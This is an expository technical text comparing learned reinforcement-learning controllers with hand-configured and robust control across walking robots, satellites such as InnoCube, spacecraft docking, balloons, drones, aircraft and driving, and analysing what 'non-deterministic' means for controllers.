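Much of the experimental evidence comes from walking robots. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) had already found that policies with memory coped with more variation in training and transferred better to the real world. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) turned this finding into a method called Rapid Motor Adaptation for a 12 kg four-legged robot.

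The method has two stages. In the first, a policy learns to walk in simulation, where 17 numbers describe the load, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. A real robot would not have these numbers. A second network compresses them into eight, which the policy receives as input. In the second stage, an adaptation module learns to estimate the same eight numbers from the last half second of states and actions. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second, and the policy uses it to choose joint positions a hundred times a second.

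The team trained the module on clumsy walking as well as good walking. They let the policy walk using the untrained module's bad estimates, then trained the module on recordings of those walks, paired with the correct values. If they had recorded only good walking, the module would not have been trained for the moments when adaptation matters most.

The simulated tests went slightly beyond the training ranges. For example, loads went up to 7 kg instead of 6, and motor strength varied from 88% to 122% of normal instead of 90% to 110%. Conditions also changed about once a second, more often than in training.

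| Controller | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Policy given the true conditions | 76.2% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation without an estimate of the conditions | 62.4% |
| Policy given estimates of the physical quantities themselves | 56.5% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation with its module switched off | 52.1% |

The adaptation module closes most of the performance gap between plain domain randomisation and perfect information. Estimating friction, load and the other physical conditions directly works much worse. Several combinations of these conditions can produce the same motion and require the same response, so the eight compressed numbers can be the same for all of them. A fault detector that must identify the exact cause has a harder task than control requires.

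Kumar and colleagues reported that the real robot had a high success rate with loads of up to 12 kg, twice the heaviest in training, though they ran only five trials per condition. With the manufacturer's controller, the robot began to sag at 8 kg. With the learned policy, it also walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70% of attempts, although its training in simulation had included no stairs. When the robot stepped onto an oily sheet, two of the estimated numbers shifted as its feet began to slip and stayed shifted while the floor was slippery. It crossed the sheet in 90% of runs.

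Half a second of memory is enough when the robot's body stays roughly the same, but Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) wanted one policy for many bodies. For *LocoFormer*, they generated about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, with and without wheels, and varied their joints, masses and motor settings widely. The policy is a transformer, a network that can refer back to many past observations at once. Its memory reaches back up to about 18 seconds and is kept after a fall, so a failed attempt can inform the next one.

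The policy receives no description of the robot's body. In simulation, Liu and colleagues tested it on ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set, scoring it from 0 to 1 on the distance covered towards a goal. It averaged 0.96, compared with 0.99 for policies trained specifically for each robot. A recurrent network trained the same way scored 0.37, and a transformer that received a description of the body but had a short memory scored 0.78.

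The team then damaged real robots:

- They locked one knee of a walking robot. It tipped forwards at first, but within two or three seconds was walking on the other three legs.
- They switched off the wheels of a rolling robot. It began to step, and went back to rolling when the wheels worked again.
- They cut off a robot's lower legs. It stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then moved forward by swinging its thighs widely.
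- They ran a robot upright on two legs without ankle motors. It fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third.

Three-legged robots were not among the generated designs, so neither a mode nor the training set covered the locked knee. The locked knee is still more familiar than a reversed wheel, because training included many joint limits and motor settings. These tests are demonstrations without success rates. The result also depends on a very broad training set, which people had to design and which took about 500 times the computing power of a policy for one robot.

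A much smaller memory can be enough if the controlled systems are more alike. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a separate policy for each of 1,000 simulated four-rotor drones, then trained one recurrent network to imitate them all. The network has only 2,084 parameters and adapts to unfamiliar drones within milliseconds. *PolyMorph* (2026) similarly uses one recurrent network to summarise recent motion for robots with different bodies.

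Other results are less encouraging. *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (2026) trained a standard PPO policy on a simulated four-legged robot with either normal legs or one shortened front leg. The policy did very well in those conditions, but when a rear leg was short instead, it did worse than networks whose weights keep changing while they run. The policy had not been trained with a short rear leg, which to a person seems a minor variation on a short front one.

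Adding memory does not always enable a policy to make this inference either. Nagano and Schaub gave one of their scheduling policies a recurrent network, hoping it would detect failed wheels from its observations. That policy did not learn to charge the battery properly until around the end of its 30 million training steps, and the version without memory learned faster. They think longer training might help.

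### The argument for adaptability and its rival

The case for learned policies rests on four premises:

1. Situations will arise for which engineers have written no mode.
2. Mode logic can then only use a control law written for something else, or enter its safe mode.
3. Training gives a policy suitable actions for a wide range of plants, including many that nobody listed.
4. The new situation is close enough to that range, and becomes visible in the observations soon enough, for the policy's action to suit it too.

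If all four premises hold, the policy will more often keep doing its job. The first is hard to deny, given the number of possible fault combinations. The second is true but proves less than it seems to, because a control law written for one situation often works in another, as with the late wheel. The walking robots support the third. The fourth depends on the case, and nobody can check it in advance for a situation that nobody has imagined.

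A serious objection to comparing learned policies only with fixed-setting modes is that this leaves out robust control, which looks for one law that provably works for every plant in a stated range. The hand-tuned satellite law is already such a law, because with one-second updates and torques within the wheel's limit, it is stable for any inertia above 0.0075 kg m², less than a fifth of the nominal value. Fujinami and colleagues place domain randomisation in the same family, but it optimises average performance across plants, whereas the best-known robust methods guard against the worst case. The scenario approach lies between the two. It draws sample plants, as domain randomisation does, but provides a guarantee that holds with a stated probability.

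Adaptive control goes further and adjusts the control law during operation. The rule for the reversed wheel is a simple adaptive controller, and an engineer who thought of that fault could write it in a few minutes. If the sensors are accurate and nothing else turns the satellite, the rule provably identifies the wiring after one second, and the proof for the ordinary law applies from then on. For drones, *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (Wafi, 2026) proves that a program's estimates of actuator and sensor faults converge to the true values if the faults are constant and there are no disturbances. If the faults change slowly and the disturbances are limited, the error stays within a bound. The paper combines this estimator with a learned controller, so an engineer doesn't have to choose between the two approaches.

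Defenders of learning can reply that these proofs need a plant simple enough to analyse. A robot whose feet slip, sink and catch in vegetation is hard to describe in equations that support a proof, whereas a simulator only has to produce examples of this behaviour. Fujinami and colleagues accept that worst-case methods might not scale to complex nonlinear plants. They also note that optimally balancing control of an unknown plant with learning about it is generally intractable. Training with memory approximates a solution to that problem.

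Someone still has to decide what the simulator varies, so part of the list of faults reappears in the training set. According to *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), recent methods for making four-legged robots tolerate faults build the faults into training. Training is also not guaranteed, in general, to find a good policy. Fujinami and colleagues prove that it does for linear plants, but their proof requires that the plants be similar enough and that training start from a controller that already stabilises all of them.

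The strength of the reply also depends on the machine. It is strong for a robot with twelve motors on loose ground but very weak for the one-axis satellite, because two hand-tuned gains provably cover a far wider range of inertia than the network was trained on.

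## Measured comparisons of learned and hand-configured control

In December 2025 the InnoCube team tested a learned policy and a hand-tuned controller on the same satellite in orbit, and the learned policy pointed the satellite more accurately. Hand-configured control has done better in other comparisons, including some tests of driving software. Most of these comparisons used conditions that the designers knew about in advance, so their success rates are weaker evidence of how a controller would perform in unanticipated situations.

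### Two controllers on one satellite

Djebko and colleagues commanded two sets of turns. In the first, the satellite repeated the same 120-degree turn every two minutes. In the second, each turn was different, ranging from 120 to 180 degrees. The first turn of each set was an exception because it started from wherever the satellite was pointing. A turn counted as settled once the error had stayed below 1 degree on all three axes for 15 seconds.

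| Result | Learned policy | Hand-tuned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated turns that settled within 1° | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Time those turns took to settle | 44–96 s | 66–74 s |
| Varied turns that settled within 1° | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Time those turns took to settle | 52–124 s | 78 s and 134 s |
| Error limit within which every turn settled | 1° | 1.8° (repeated), 2.0° (varied) |

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two controllers were equally good and the turns were independent, the probability that the hand-tuned controller would account for all eight failures is less than one in a thousand. The turns are not independent, though, because one badly chosen gain affects all of them.

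The low gain in roll may explain most of the failures. InnoCube turns most easily in roll, so its designers gave that axis about a fifth of the gain they used on the other two. In the repeated turns, the average roll error after settling reached 1.6 degrees, while the averages on the other axes never went much above half a degree. When the satellite is 1 degree off target in roll, the control law commands a torque of 0.007 mN·m. The team's model of the wheels has a minimum torque of 0.015 mN·m, which the law does not command until the error is about 2 degrees. The satellite could therefore stop 1.8 degrees from its target and stay there.

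Increasing the roll gain to slightly more than twice its current value would shrink this dead zone to 1 degree and still meet the stability condition for one-second updates. The real wheels also behave unreliably at low speed, so only a flight with the higher gain could confirm the explanation.

Nobody had a reason to make that change before launch, because the most demanding task in the satellite's original mission, pointing a reflector at a laser station, allows an error of 17 degrees. The policy's reward, however, rises sharply once the error is below 1 degree. The two controllers had different targets, and Djebko and colleagues present the hand-tuned results as context rather than as a direct performance comparison. They also note that the hand-tuned controller moved the satellite more smoothly.

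The policy settled no faster than the hand-tuned controller. On the third, fifth and sixth repeated turns, where both settled, the policy took 66, 96 and 74 seconds and the hand-tuned controller took 66, 72 and 74. The policy was also slower in orbit than in simulation, averaging 66 seconds for the repeated set compared with 34 when the team simulated the same turns. Once settled, it pointed about equally well in both.

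All the accuracy figures rely on gyroscopes, because InnoCube has no star tracker. The satellite estimates its angle by adding up its measured turning rates, so slow gyroscope drift would not appear as a pointing error for either controller.

The flights tested adaptability less than the training ranges suggest. The team varied the inertia by 15% in training, but the refined estimate of the real value differed from the original design figure by at most 2.5%. The wheels' start-up delays were unexpectedly outside the trained range, though of a familiar kind. In one flight, the three wheels began to respond one after another while the satellite was already turning at 6 degrees per second, and the policy settled it within 58 seconds of the start. In another, one wheel twice failed to respond to commands for several seconds near zero speed. The policy kept the satellite under control but took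 132 seconds to settle it.

The success rates in the table are weak evidence of how well the two controllers handle start-up delays. These delays occur only when the wheels switch on, so they could affect only the first turn of each set. The first turns also had different starting conditions. In the repeated set, the policy started 27 degrees off target, and the hand-tuned controller started 53 degrees off with the satellite turning faster.

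The largest departure from training came in the first flight, on 30 October 2025. An earlier version of the network had learned to turn the satellite with up to 2 mN·m of torque, but the operators had since limited the wheels to about 15% of that. The satellite still settled within 1 degree after 114 seconds, and the run-time monitor, which could switch off the policy, did not intervene in this or any later flight. The hand-tuned controller made no matching flight, so this result is evidence that the policy is robust, but not that it outperforms the hand-tuned controller.

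### Completing a docking and keeping within limits

Pointing can be judged by accuracy alone, but docking needs at least two measures of success, because a spacecraft must reach its target without approaching too fast or from the wrong side. In *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking*, Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez (2026) simulated a refuelling spacecraft with seventeen operating limits, including a cone-shaped approach corridor and a speed limit that depends on the distance to the target.

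The hand-configured rival was a linear quadratic regulator (LQR) that followed a planned approach path. Engineers design an LQR by choosing how much they care about errors and about control effort. A computer then calculates the gains that minimise the total over time of

xᵀQx + uᵀRu

where x is the error, u is the command, and Q and R hold the engineers' chosen weights.

The LQR captured the target in every episode, while the policy captured it in 78.7% of episodes, with a spread of 21.1 percentage points. But the LQR broke limits on 33.1% of steps, and the policy's overall violation rate was a third of the LQR's. Neither controller is acceptable in its current form if every limit protects against a collision.

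The LQR could not take the limits into account. Its penalty grows smoothly with speed, so even if the limit is 5 cm/s, the penalty at 5.1 cm/s is only 4% higher than at 5.0. The policy's training, by contrast, penalized violations directly. Model predictive control would be a better-matched comparison, because it repeatedly searches for the best sequence of commands that stays within stated limits. *SCoCaT* (Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this search needs more computing power than flight-qualified hardware provides. If so, the network has the advantage of needing less computing power, which is different from an advantage in adaptability.

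*SCoCaT* also explains why a policy that learned to respect limits may fail to finish. The underlying training method gives each violation a probability δ of cutting off all future reward. In the final half metre of a docking, any speed above 5 cm/s counts as a violation, so entering the docking area is risky while the policy is still learning. Hovering just outside it is safe and pays almost as well. Suppose the policy can earn a reward R per step by hovering or r per step in the docking area, where it also incurs a violation at every step. The totals are

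hovering: R/(1−γ)

docking: (1−δ)·r/(1−γ·(1−δ))

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.3, if R exceeds 2.3% of r, hovering earns more reward than docking, and the policy that earns the most reward never docks.

On a simulated small satellite, a policy trained in this way stayed within its limits 97.1% of the time, but it entered the docking corridor in only 3.7% of episodes and never completed the task. Arora and colleagues added a second value network that ignores the cut-offs and predicts how long the satellite will stay correctly docked. The completion rate rose to 79.4%, while compliance with the limits fell to 94.5%. Ordinary PPO, trained without the limits, completed more dockings but stayed within the limits only 83.9% of the time and broke the docking speed limit twelve times as often.

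A single success rate can therefore make either kind of controller look better, since a hand-tuned controller may capture every time but exceed the speed limit, and a learned policy may stay within the limit by not docking. In the comparison with the LQR, the task and its limits were also known when both controllers were designed, so the result applies to ordinary operation rather than unanticipated situations.

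### Balloons and racing drones

An earlier field test used stratospheric balloons from Loon, a sister company of Google that provided internet access by balloon until it closed in 2021. The balloons had no propulsion, so they held their position by rising or sinking into winds that blew in a useful direction. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) compared a learned controller with the algorithm that Loon's engineers had designed. The trials included a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific Ocean, and the learned controller was better at keeping balloons near their stations.

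Loon's existing algorithm was a strong baseline because the company depended on it and had every reason to make it work well. The unpredictable element in this test was the wind, which forecasts describe only roughly. The team had trained the network to handle this by adding random variations to historical wind data. The particular winds over the Pacific were new, but both sets of designers expected uncertain wind.

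Drone racing shows more clearly where a learned policy's advantage can come from. *Reaching the limit in autonomous racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning with optimal control, which uses a mathematical model of the drone to calculate the best commands. In the usual optimal-control approach, a planner first computes a fast path through the gates, and a second program then makes the drone follow it.

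The learned policy was faster, reaching 108 km/h on a real drone. Song and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning won because it could optimise a better objective, not because it optimised the same objective better. If unmodelled air resistance pushes a drone half a metre off its planned path, a path follower will use thrust to get back to that path, even if a different route to the next gate is now quicker. A policy rewarded for progress through the gates can take the quicker route.

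This matters whenever conditions differ from the model, because every intermediate target depends on assumptions made before the flight. But the advantage comes from the objective as much as from the learning. An optimal controller that could recalculate its route quickly enough would also benefit, and a policy trained to follow the planned path would lose some of its ability to respond. The same applies to InnoCube, where only one of the two designs aimed for 1 degree.

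### Faults on simulated machines

A broken part is a harder test than wind or air resistance, because it can remove a capability that the controller relies on. A satellite with three reaction wheels and no spare loses direct control of one axis when a wheel fails. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control*, El Hariry, Cini and colleagues (2025) trained ten policies for such a satellite, one for normal operation and one for each of the nine combinations of a failed wheel and a satellite axis that operators might want to point at a target.

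With all wheels working, all 10,000 simulated turns came within 0.57 degrees of the target in under 100 seconds. If no turn in a random sample of that size fails, the true failure rate for similar turns is probably below 0.03%. With one wheel disabled, the results varied more, depending on which wheel had failed and which axis had to point at the target. The team also ran tens of turns on the satellite's ground hardware, where the policies guided it towards its targets despite communication delays, which had been included in their training.

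The designers therefore fully anticipated the complete failure of one wheel. They trained each policy with its own fault, and in the hardware tests the operators specified at the start whether a wheel had failed and which one. The ten policies work like a set of modes with neural networks as their control laws, and choosing among them still requires fault detection and mode logic. Learning may still be useful because a full turning manoeuvre with two wheels is difficult to design. El Hariry and colleagues describe the existing control methods for it as working only under special assumptions.

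*Satellite Reorientation Using Reinforcement Learning Under Unknown Attitude Failure* (Willoughby, 2025) presents a learned policy that works without identifying the fault. The policy is a last resort for a deep-space satellite that has lost contact with Earth and that conventional methods have failed to recover. It has to point the antenna at Earth while keeping enough sunlight on the solar panels to charge the battery. The reward is based on those two goals and not on the cause of the failure, so the same design can be used for many faults.

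In simulation the policy did well when actuators were noisy or misaligned, or when too few of them worked. It needed no information about the fault or the maximum size of the disturbances, although Willoughby still had to choose which failures to simulate. Because the policy is meant for use after every other method has failed, it is worth trying even if it restores contact in only some cases, but this does not establish that it would outperform a working fault-tolerant controller.

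Later work from the same research line suggests that such results depend heavily on training. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier policy for this task as sensitive to its starting conditions, and another group's satellite policy as poor in every test with gyroscope faults. The policy from Zhang's group outperformed the earlier one in several scenarios, including some with two disturbances at once. Mirji and Ahmadi, in *Reinforcement Learning*, extend the work towards real-time tests with a processor in the loop, using a policy trained with varied inertia, external torque and actuator limits.

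Loss of control in flight caused more than 61% of deaths in commercial aviation accidents from 2009 to 2018, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Dally, 2021). Autopilots typically look up their gains in a table that engineers have prepared for known speeds and altitudes. A sudden failure can change the aircraft's response so much that no entry in the table fits.

Dally, working at Delft University of Technology, trained a policy to fly a simulated Cessna Citation jet and tested it with six failures:

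- a rudder stuck at 15 degrees
- ailerons, which roll the aircraft, with 70% less effect
- an elevator, which pitches the nose up or down, with a reduced range
- a partly missing horizontal tail
- ice on the aircraft
- a shifted centre of gravity

The aircraft remained stable and completed its climbing turn in all six cases. These failures are serious, but most of the controls still push the aircraft in the usual direction, so its behavior changes less than that of a satellite with a reversed wheel. Conventional control also includes stronger methods than a table of fixed gains. Dally notes that newer adaptive controllers have already succeeded in flight tests on business jets, though they still depend partly on a model of the aircraft.

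A test on a simulated submarine reactor shows the difference between handling a new cause and handling a new range of conditions. When a coolant pump fails, the reactor can run at reduced power on natural circulation, in which hot water rises and cooler water sinks. In *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues trained a policy to keep as many of eight heaters on as possible without overheating the water. The heaters represent the reactor's heat output.

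The team then tilted the simulated reactor and weakened one of its heat exchangers. The policy turned off more heaters in response. Its inputs included recent temperatures, which can rise for many reasons, so it did not need to diagnose the exchanger fault. But a hand-written rule that turns off heaters as the temperature nears its limit would respond in basically the same way, so the test does not show that learning was necessary.

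Montana and colleagues trained the policy with temperature sensor errors of 1 degree, chosen to disrupt it as much as possible. When larger errors occurred in testing, the water exceeded its temperature limit. The policy still did better than one trained without errors, which supports the case for varied training, but it was not reliably robust to errors larger than those it was trained on.

### Written rules against learned drivers

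*Optimizing driving entity switching of semi-automated vehicles under automation degradation*, by Bakos at Delft, studies a decision that resembles mode logic. A car can drive itself in some conditions, and a supervisory program decides when to hand control to the human driver, when to take it back and when to stop at the roadside. Bakos wrote a decision tree by hand and compared it with two deep Q-networks, which learn to estimate the future reward of each available action. The program then picks the action with the highest estimate.

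Each controller ran for 5,000 simulated episodes, with these results:

| Measure | Decision tree | Q-network with extensions | Basic Q-network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes that ended in an accident | 1.3% | 2.6% | 17.9% |
| Handovers to the human that had the driver's approval | 100% | 58% | 22% |
| Emergency stops that were justified | 100% | 57% | 81% |

The better network had twice as many accidents as the tree. Bakos ran more than 200 training experiments with different rewards, but none produced a network with as few accidents as the tree. The tree also collected more reward than the networks, although nobody had optimised it for reward. Training had therefore failed to find the behaviour that earned the most reward, which is a different problem from the poorly chosen objective in drone racing.

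The study's design favoured the tree because Bakos wrote both the tree and the simulator, which provided exact values for quantities such as the time until the driver would be ready. The simulator also reported any failure of the automated system immediately. Failures occurred at random times in half of the episodes, but the tree had a branch for them and the networks had been trained on them. Bakos expects that the tree would do badly with noisy measurements and that a well-trained network could cope better. The study did not test this, so it supports the tree only where the inputs are reliable and the designer knows the possible cases in advance.

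*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) also found that a rule-based planner outperformed learned ones. A planner decides where the car should be over the next few seconds. The result came from simulations on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving, in which the planner's decisions determined the car's movements. The rule-based planner follows the centre of the lane, considers several speeds and small sideways shifts, predicts the outcome of each and picks the one with the best score. A version with a learned component for predicting positions further ahead won the 2023 nuPlan competition.

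The losing planners had mostly learned by imitating recorded human drivers, which provides little practice at recovering from mistakes. The result is therefore strong evidence against learning to drive this way, but weaker evidence against reinforcement learning, which includes such practice.

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy in a simulator where all the cars learned by driving among one another, for a total of 1.6 billion kilometres. The policy used no human driving data in training, but it outperformed the previous best systems on three driving benchmarks, including nuPlan. In the team's own simulator, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

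The ranking on nuPlan reversed within two years, so the 2023 result was not evidence of a lasting limit on learned control. The self-play result is also limited in scope. The policy had to cope with benchmark drivers that behaved differently from the cars in training, but these were still road users in traffic. Handling a power cut that darkens traffic lights across a city, or a police officer waving cars into the wrong lane, may require information that the simulator never represented.

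### What would make a comparison fair

The first requirement is equal tuning effort. The final round of InnoCube's training used a billion simulated steps, while engineers set the other controller's gains by hand for a less demanding mission. A computer could also tune those gains for the 1-degree target. Trying 1,000 sets of gains on 100 practice turns of 100 seconds each would take ten million steps, or 1% of the policy's final training round. If the hand-configured controller still failed after such a search, its failure would be much stronger evidence for learning.

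Tuning effort also includes discarded attempts. For each of their controllers, El Hariry and colleagues trained ten networks with different random starting weights and kept the best. Designers of a hand-tuned controller should likewise be allowed to choose the best of several attempts. The selected controllers then need testing on new episodes, because the highest of ten scores tends to be partly luck. Retraining the policy several times would also show how much the result depends on chance in training.

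Both designs must also be based on equal knowledge of the plant and the task. The engineer should know the range of conditions the policy was trained on and be free to use robust or adaptive control. The same limits on speed, approach angle and computing power must apply to both designs. In the docking comparison, model predictive control would meet the limits on speed and approach angle but may need more computing power than a small satellite has.

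A test of unanticipated situations must use faults that neither design team knows in advance. An independent group could draw up the list and keep it sealed until both controllers were final. If the designers know that a satellite's wheel can lose up to 20% of its torque, the sealed tests could include a 15% loss, a 60% loss and a reversed wheel. The group should report these results separately, because an average could hide a complete failure on the reversed wheel.

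The scoring also has to account for safe modes. A satellite in safe mode has survived but stopped working, while a policy that keeps trying to point the camera may complete the mission or drain the battery. Separate measures would distinguish these outcomes by recording whether the system completed its task, whether it stayed within its safety limits and whether engineers could still recover it.

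Finally, a comparison needs enough runs to detect the smallest difference that matters. Distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 80% one takes about 200 independent runs per controller, by the usual statistical standards. A simulator can provide those in minutes. At seven turns per experiment, InnoCube would need 29 experiments for each controller, so flights are better used to check whether the simulator's results hold in orbit.

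## What "non-deterministic" means when said of a controller

EUROCAE's *WG-114*, which describes the working group that prepares European aviation standards for AI, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" and contrasts them with other avionics software. Many arguments against learned controllers start from the same idea. But engineers use "non-deterministic" for at least six different properties, and both InnoCube's learned policy and many hand-written mode systems have some of them.

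### Six meanings and their tests

In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, calls a system deterministic if identical inputs produce identical outputs. The answer then depends on what counts as an input. If only the current sensor reading counts, a thermostat with two modes is non-deterministic, because at 20 degrees its heating may be on or off. If everything in the computer's memory counts, almost any program is deterministic, even one that uses random numbers. Separate tests are clearer:

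| Meaning | Test | Frozen network using its mean action | Hand-written modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller draws actions at random | Supply the same inputs and memory twice and compare the actions | No | No |
| Rounding differs between runs or processors | Run the same inputs on each processor and compare every digit | Possible | Possible |
| Training can end in different networks | Train again from different random starting weights | Yes | Two engineers may choose different gains |
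| Learning continues in service | Compare the stored weights or gains before and after use | No | Only if the gains adapt |
| The action depends on the past | Supply the same current readings after different histories | If it has memory | Yes, through the current mode |
| Engineers cannot predict the action | Ask them for a forecast before each run | Often | Sometimes |

Only the first property involves chance in each decision. In the PPO example, a half-trained network responded to a satellite 10 degrees off target with a mean torque of −0.30 mN·m and a standard deviation of 0.20 mN·m. A controller that sampled from this distribution would push the satellite away from its target about once in fifteen draws, while one that used the mean would command −0.30 mN·m every time.

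Computers usually generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a stored number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so engineers who record the seed can replay a sampled policy exactly. This helps them investigate a fault, but one draw in fifteen still goes the wrong way.

Even in training, a controller can explore randomly without drawing new random numbers every second. To avoid oscillating commands, Djebko and colleagues used a method in which the deviation from the mean action is a function of the satellite's state. The program redrew the function's random coefficients once per batch of practice, which was 2,000 steps in the final round. Between redraws, similar situations produced similar deviations. The program on the satellite computes its torques in a single pass through the network, which suggests that it used the mean action in orbit.

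A forward pass through a trained network is fixed arithmetic with no randomness. InnoCube's network needs about 10,900 multiplications for each set of torques, and the one-axis hand-tuned law needs two. If the processor does the arithmetic the same way each time, both controllers return exactly the same torque for the same inputs.

### Where identical programs can still differ

The arithmetic can vary because computers round their results, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, each sum rounds back to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Ordinary 32-bit numbers have about seven significant digits, so the differences are far smaller. They can still occur when a processor splits a long sum among parallel units,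 because it may not always combine the parts in the same order. A simple microcontroller running a fixed program, like the one on InnoCube, adds the numbers in the same order every time.

Feedback normally corrects rounding differences this small. They matter more at thresholds, which mode logic has by design. Suppose a satellite may leave its Rate Damp mode once it turns more slowly than 0.5 degrees per second. If one computer calculates 0.4999999 and another 0.5000001, they choose different modes and may command very different torques. A network built from smooth functions would usually produce almost the same torque in both cases. Rounding can therefore be a bigger problem for hand-written modes than for a learned policy, particularly when redundant computers compare their outputs.

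Training is a different source of variation, because chance affects which function it produces but does not make that function random. The ten networks that El Hariry and colleagues trained for each satellite controller behaved differently from one another, but each was fixed once training had ended. EASA lists the "stochastic origin" of machine-learning models, along with their complexity, among the reasons their behaviour is hard to understand. InnoCube can store several network files, and operators can choose between them by command, so a test result applies only to the file tested, not to everything the training method might produce.

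EASA also distinguishes offline learning, which ends with a frozen model, from online learning, which keeps updating the model in operation. An online learner may respond differently to the same observation a week later, even if it never draws a random number, so engineers would have to show that every version it could become is acceptable. The same is true of hand-written adaptive control, such as the switching algorithm by Abbaszadeh Chekan and colleagues, which revises its dwell time as data arrive.

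Memory can have a similar effect without any learning. Because InnoCube's network also receives the previous second's readings, the same current attitude can lead to different torques. To reproduce a torque, a test engineer only has to set the previous readings as well as the current ones.

Varying results in orbit also do not show that a controller acts randomly. InnoCube's learned policy took varying times to settle when it repeated the same turn, but the hand-tuned law, which is certainly fixed, also settled within 1 degree on only some of its repeated turns. Sensor noise, unreliable wheels and wheel speeds left over from the previous turn all change what a controller observes. To find out whether the controller itself varies, engineers would feed the recorded observations to the same program on the ground and compare the torques. The published telemetry is too sparse for a complete replay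 because it has only one record every two seconds, while the controller acted every second.

### Fixed but hard to predict

EASA defines predictability separately from determinism, as the degree to which someone can make a correct quantitative forecast of a system's state. Excessive complexity can limit predictability. Working out one set of torques from InnoCube's network with a pocket calculator would take about 30 hours, at ten seconds per multiplication. A computer can do it in milliseconds, but the output for one observation does not establish the output for the next, and nobody can test every possible observation.

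Small changes to the input can also have large effects. In EASA's example, an attacker projects images onto a runway, causing an automated landing assistant to warn the pilot of an object that is not there. The assistant could be deterministic, giving the same false warning every time it received those images, and still surprise its designers.

Hand-written systems can surprise their designers too. Han and colleagues found combinations of ArduPilot settings that can cause failures without random numbers. These failures were hard to foresee because nobody had worked out how the settings interact.

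EUROCAE's phrase is therefore accurate for policies that sample their actions and, in a practical sense, for models that keep learning in service. It is wrong for a frozen network that always outputs its mean action and runs on fixed arithmetic, which is as deterministic as a hand-written control law. Such a network's complexity still makes proofs harder, even without randomness.

### When random actions earn more

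Sampling actions in service may benefit a controller, depending on what it can observe and what it has to achieve. If sampling brings no benefit, designers can always use the mean action instead.

Suppose the controller observes the full state and has a single total reward to maximise. In some state, one action leads to an expected total of 10 and another to 8. Choosing the first with probability p gives 8 + 2p, which is highest when p is 1. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the controller loses no reward by always taking the best action. Doing this in every state gives a deterministic policy that no random policy can beat. According to *Geometry of Policy Improvement* (2017), this holds generally for fully observed problems, and a controller without memory needs less randomness the more information it has about the state. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization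 in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that wherever an observation can come from only one state, the policy can act deterministically without losing reward.

Training needs random actions for exploration, but the finished policy may not need them. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, add noise to the actions or weights of a deterministic policy during training and then switch it off. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this converges to the best deterministic policy that satisfies limits on average cost. They note that real applications often require deterministic policies for reliability, safety and traceability.

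But switching off the noise changes the policy, so engineers must test the version they will use. A drone that learned to pass a wall while random actions pushed it half a metre off course would learn to keep a wide margin. Without the noise, it would still keep that margin, although it could safely fly closer.

Randomness can help when the controller cannot observe the full state and has no memory. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give an example with two states that look identical. In each state, one action earns a reward and moves the system to the other state, while the other action incurs an equal loss and leaves it where it is. The rewarding action differs between the states.

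With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a controller that always chooses the same action earns at most one reward before it gets stuck, for a total of −8. A controller that chooses by coin flip averages 0. The fixed controller's total gets worse as the stakes increase, so random action can be better than any fixed choice by an arbitrarily large amount.

But alternating between the two actions earns at least 8 out of a possible 10. The controller may lose once at the start, and then every action is correct. It only has to remember which action comes next. The rule for the reversed satellite wheel also uses memory instead of chance.

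Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, study controllers that cycle through several deterministic rules. In one example, a correct action moves the system forward and a wrong one sends it back to the start, but many positions look alike. Out of a possible 10, the best fixed response to each observation scores 4.0, a cycle of three rules scores 7.5, and a cycle of nine scores 9.6. Longer cycles are not always better, since a cycle of four scores only 6.2. All of these controllers are deterministic if the position in the cycle counts as part of the input.

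An adversary gives a stronger reason to act randomly. Suppose a patrol drone can watch one of two gates each night, and an intruder knows its program. If the drone follows a fixed schedule, the intruder always picks the other gate, but if it chooses at random, it catches the intruder half the time, provided the intruder cannot predict the draw. Memory does not help the drone, because an intruder who knows its program and history can work out any deterministic choice. Most faults in satellites and aircraft, such as worn bearings, are different because they do not occur in response to the controller's plans.

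### Limits on average cost

Randomness can also help a fully informed controller whose average cost is limited. Suppose the controller repeatedly chooses between two actions, one with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, and the other with a reward and cost of 0. Its average cost may not exceed 0.3.

If the controller takes the costly action with probability p, its averages are

reward = 10·p and cost = p

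so the best permitted choice is p = 0.3, which earns 3 per step. A controller that has to make the same choice every time cannot use the costly action at all, so it earns 0.

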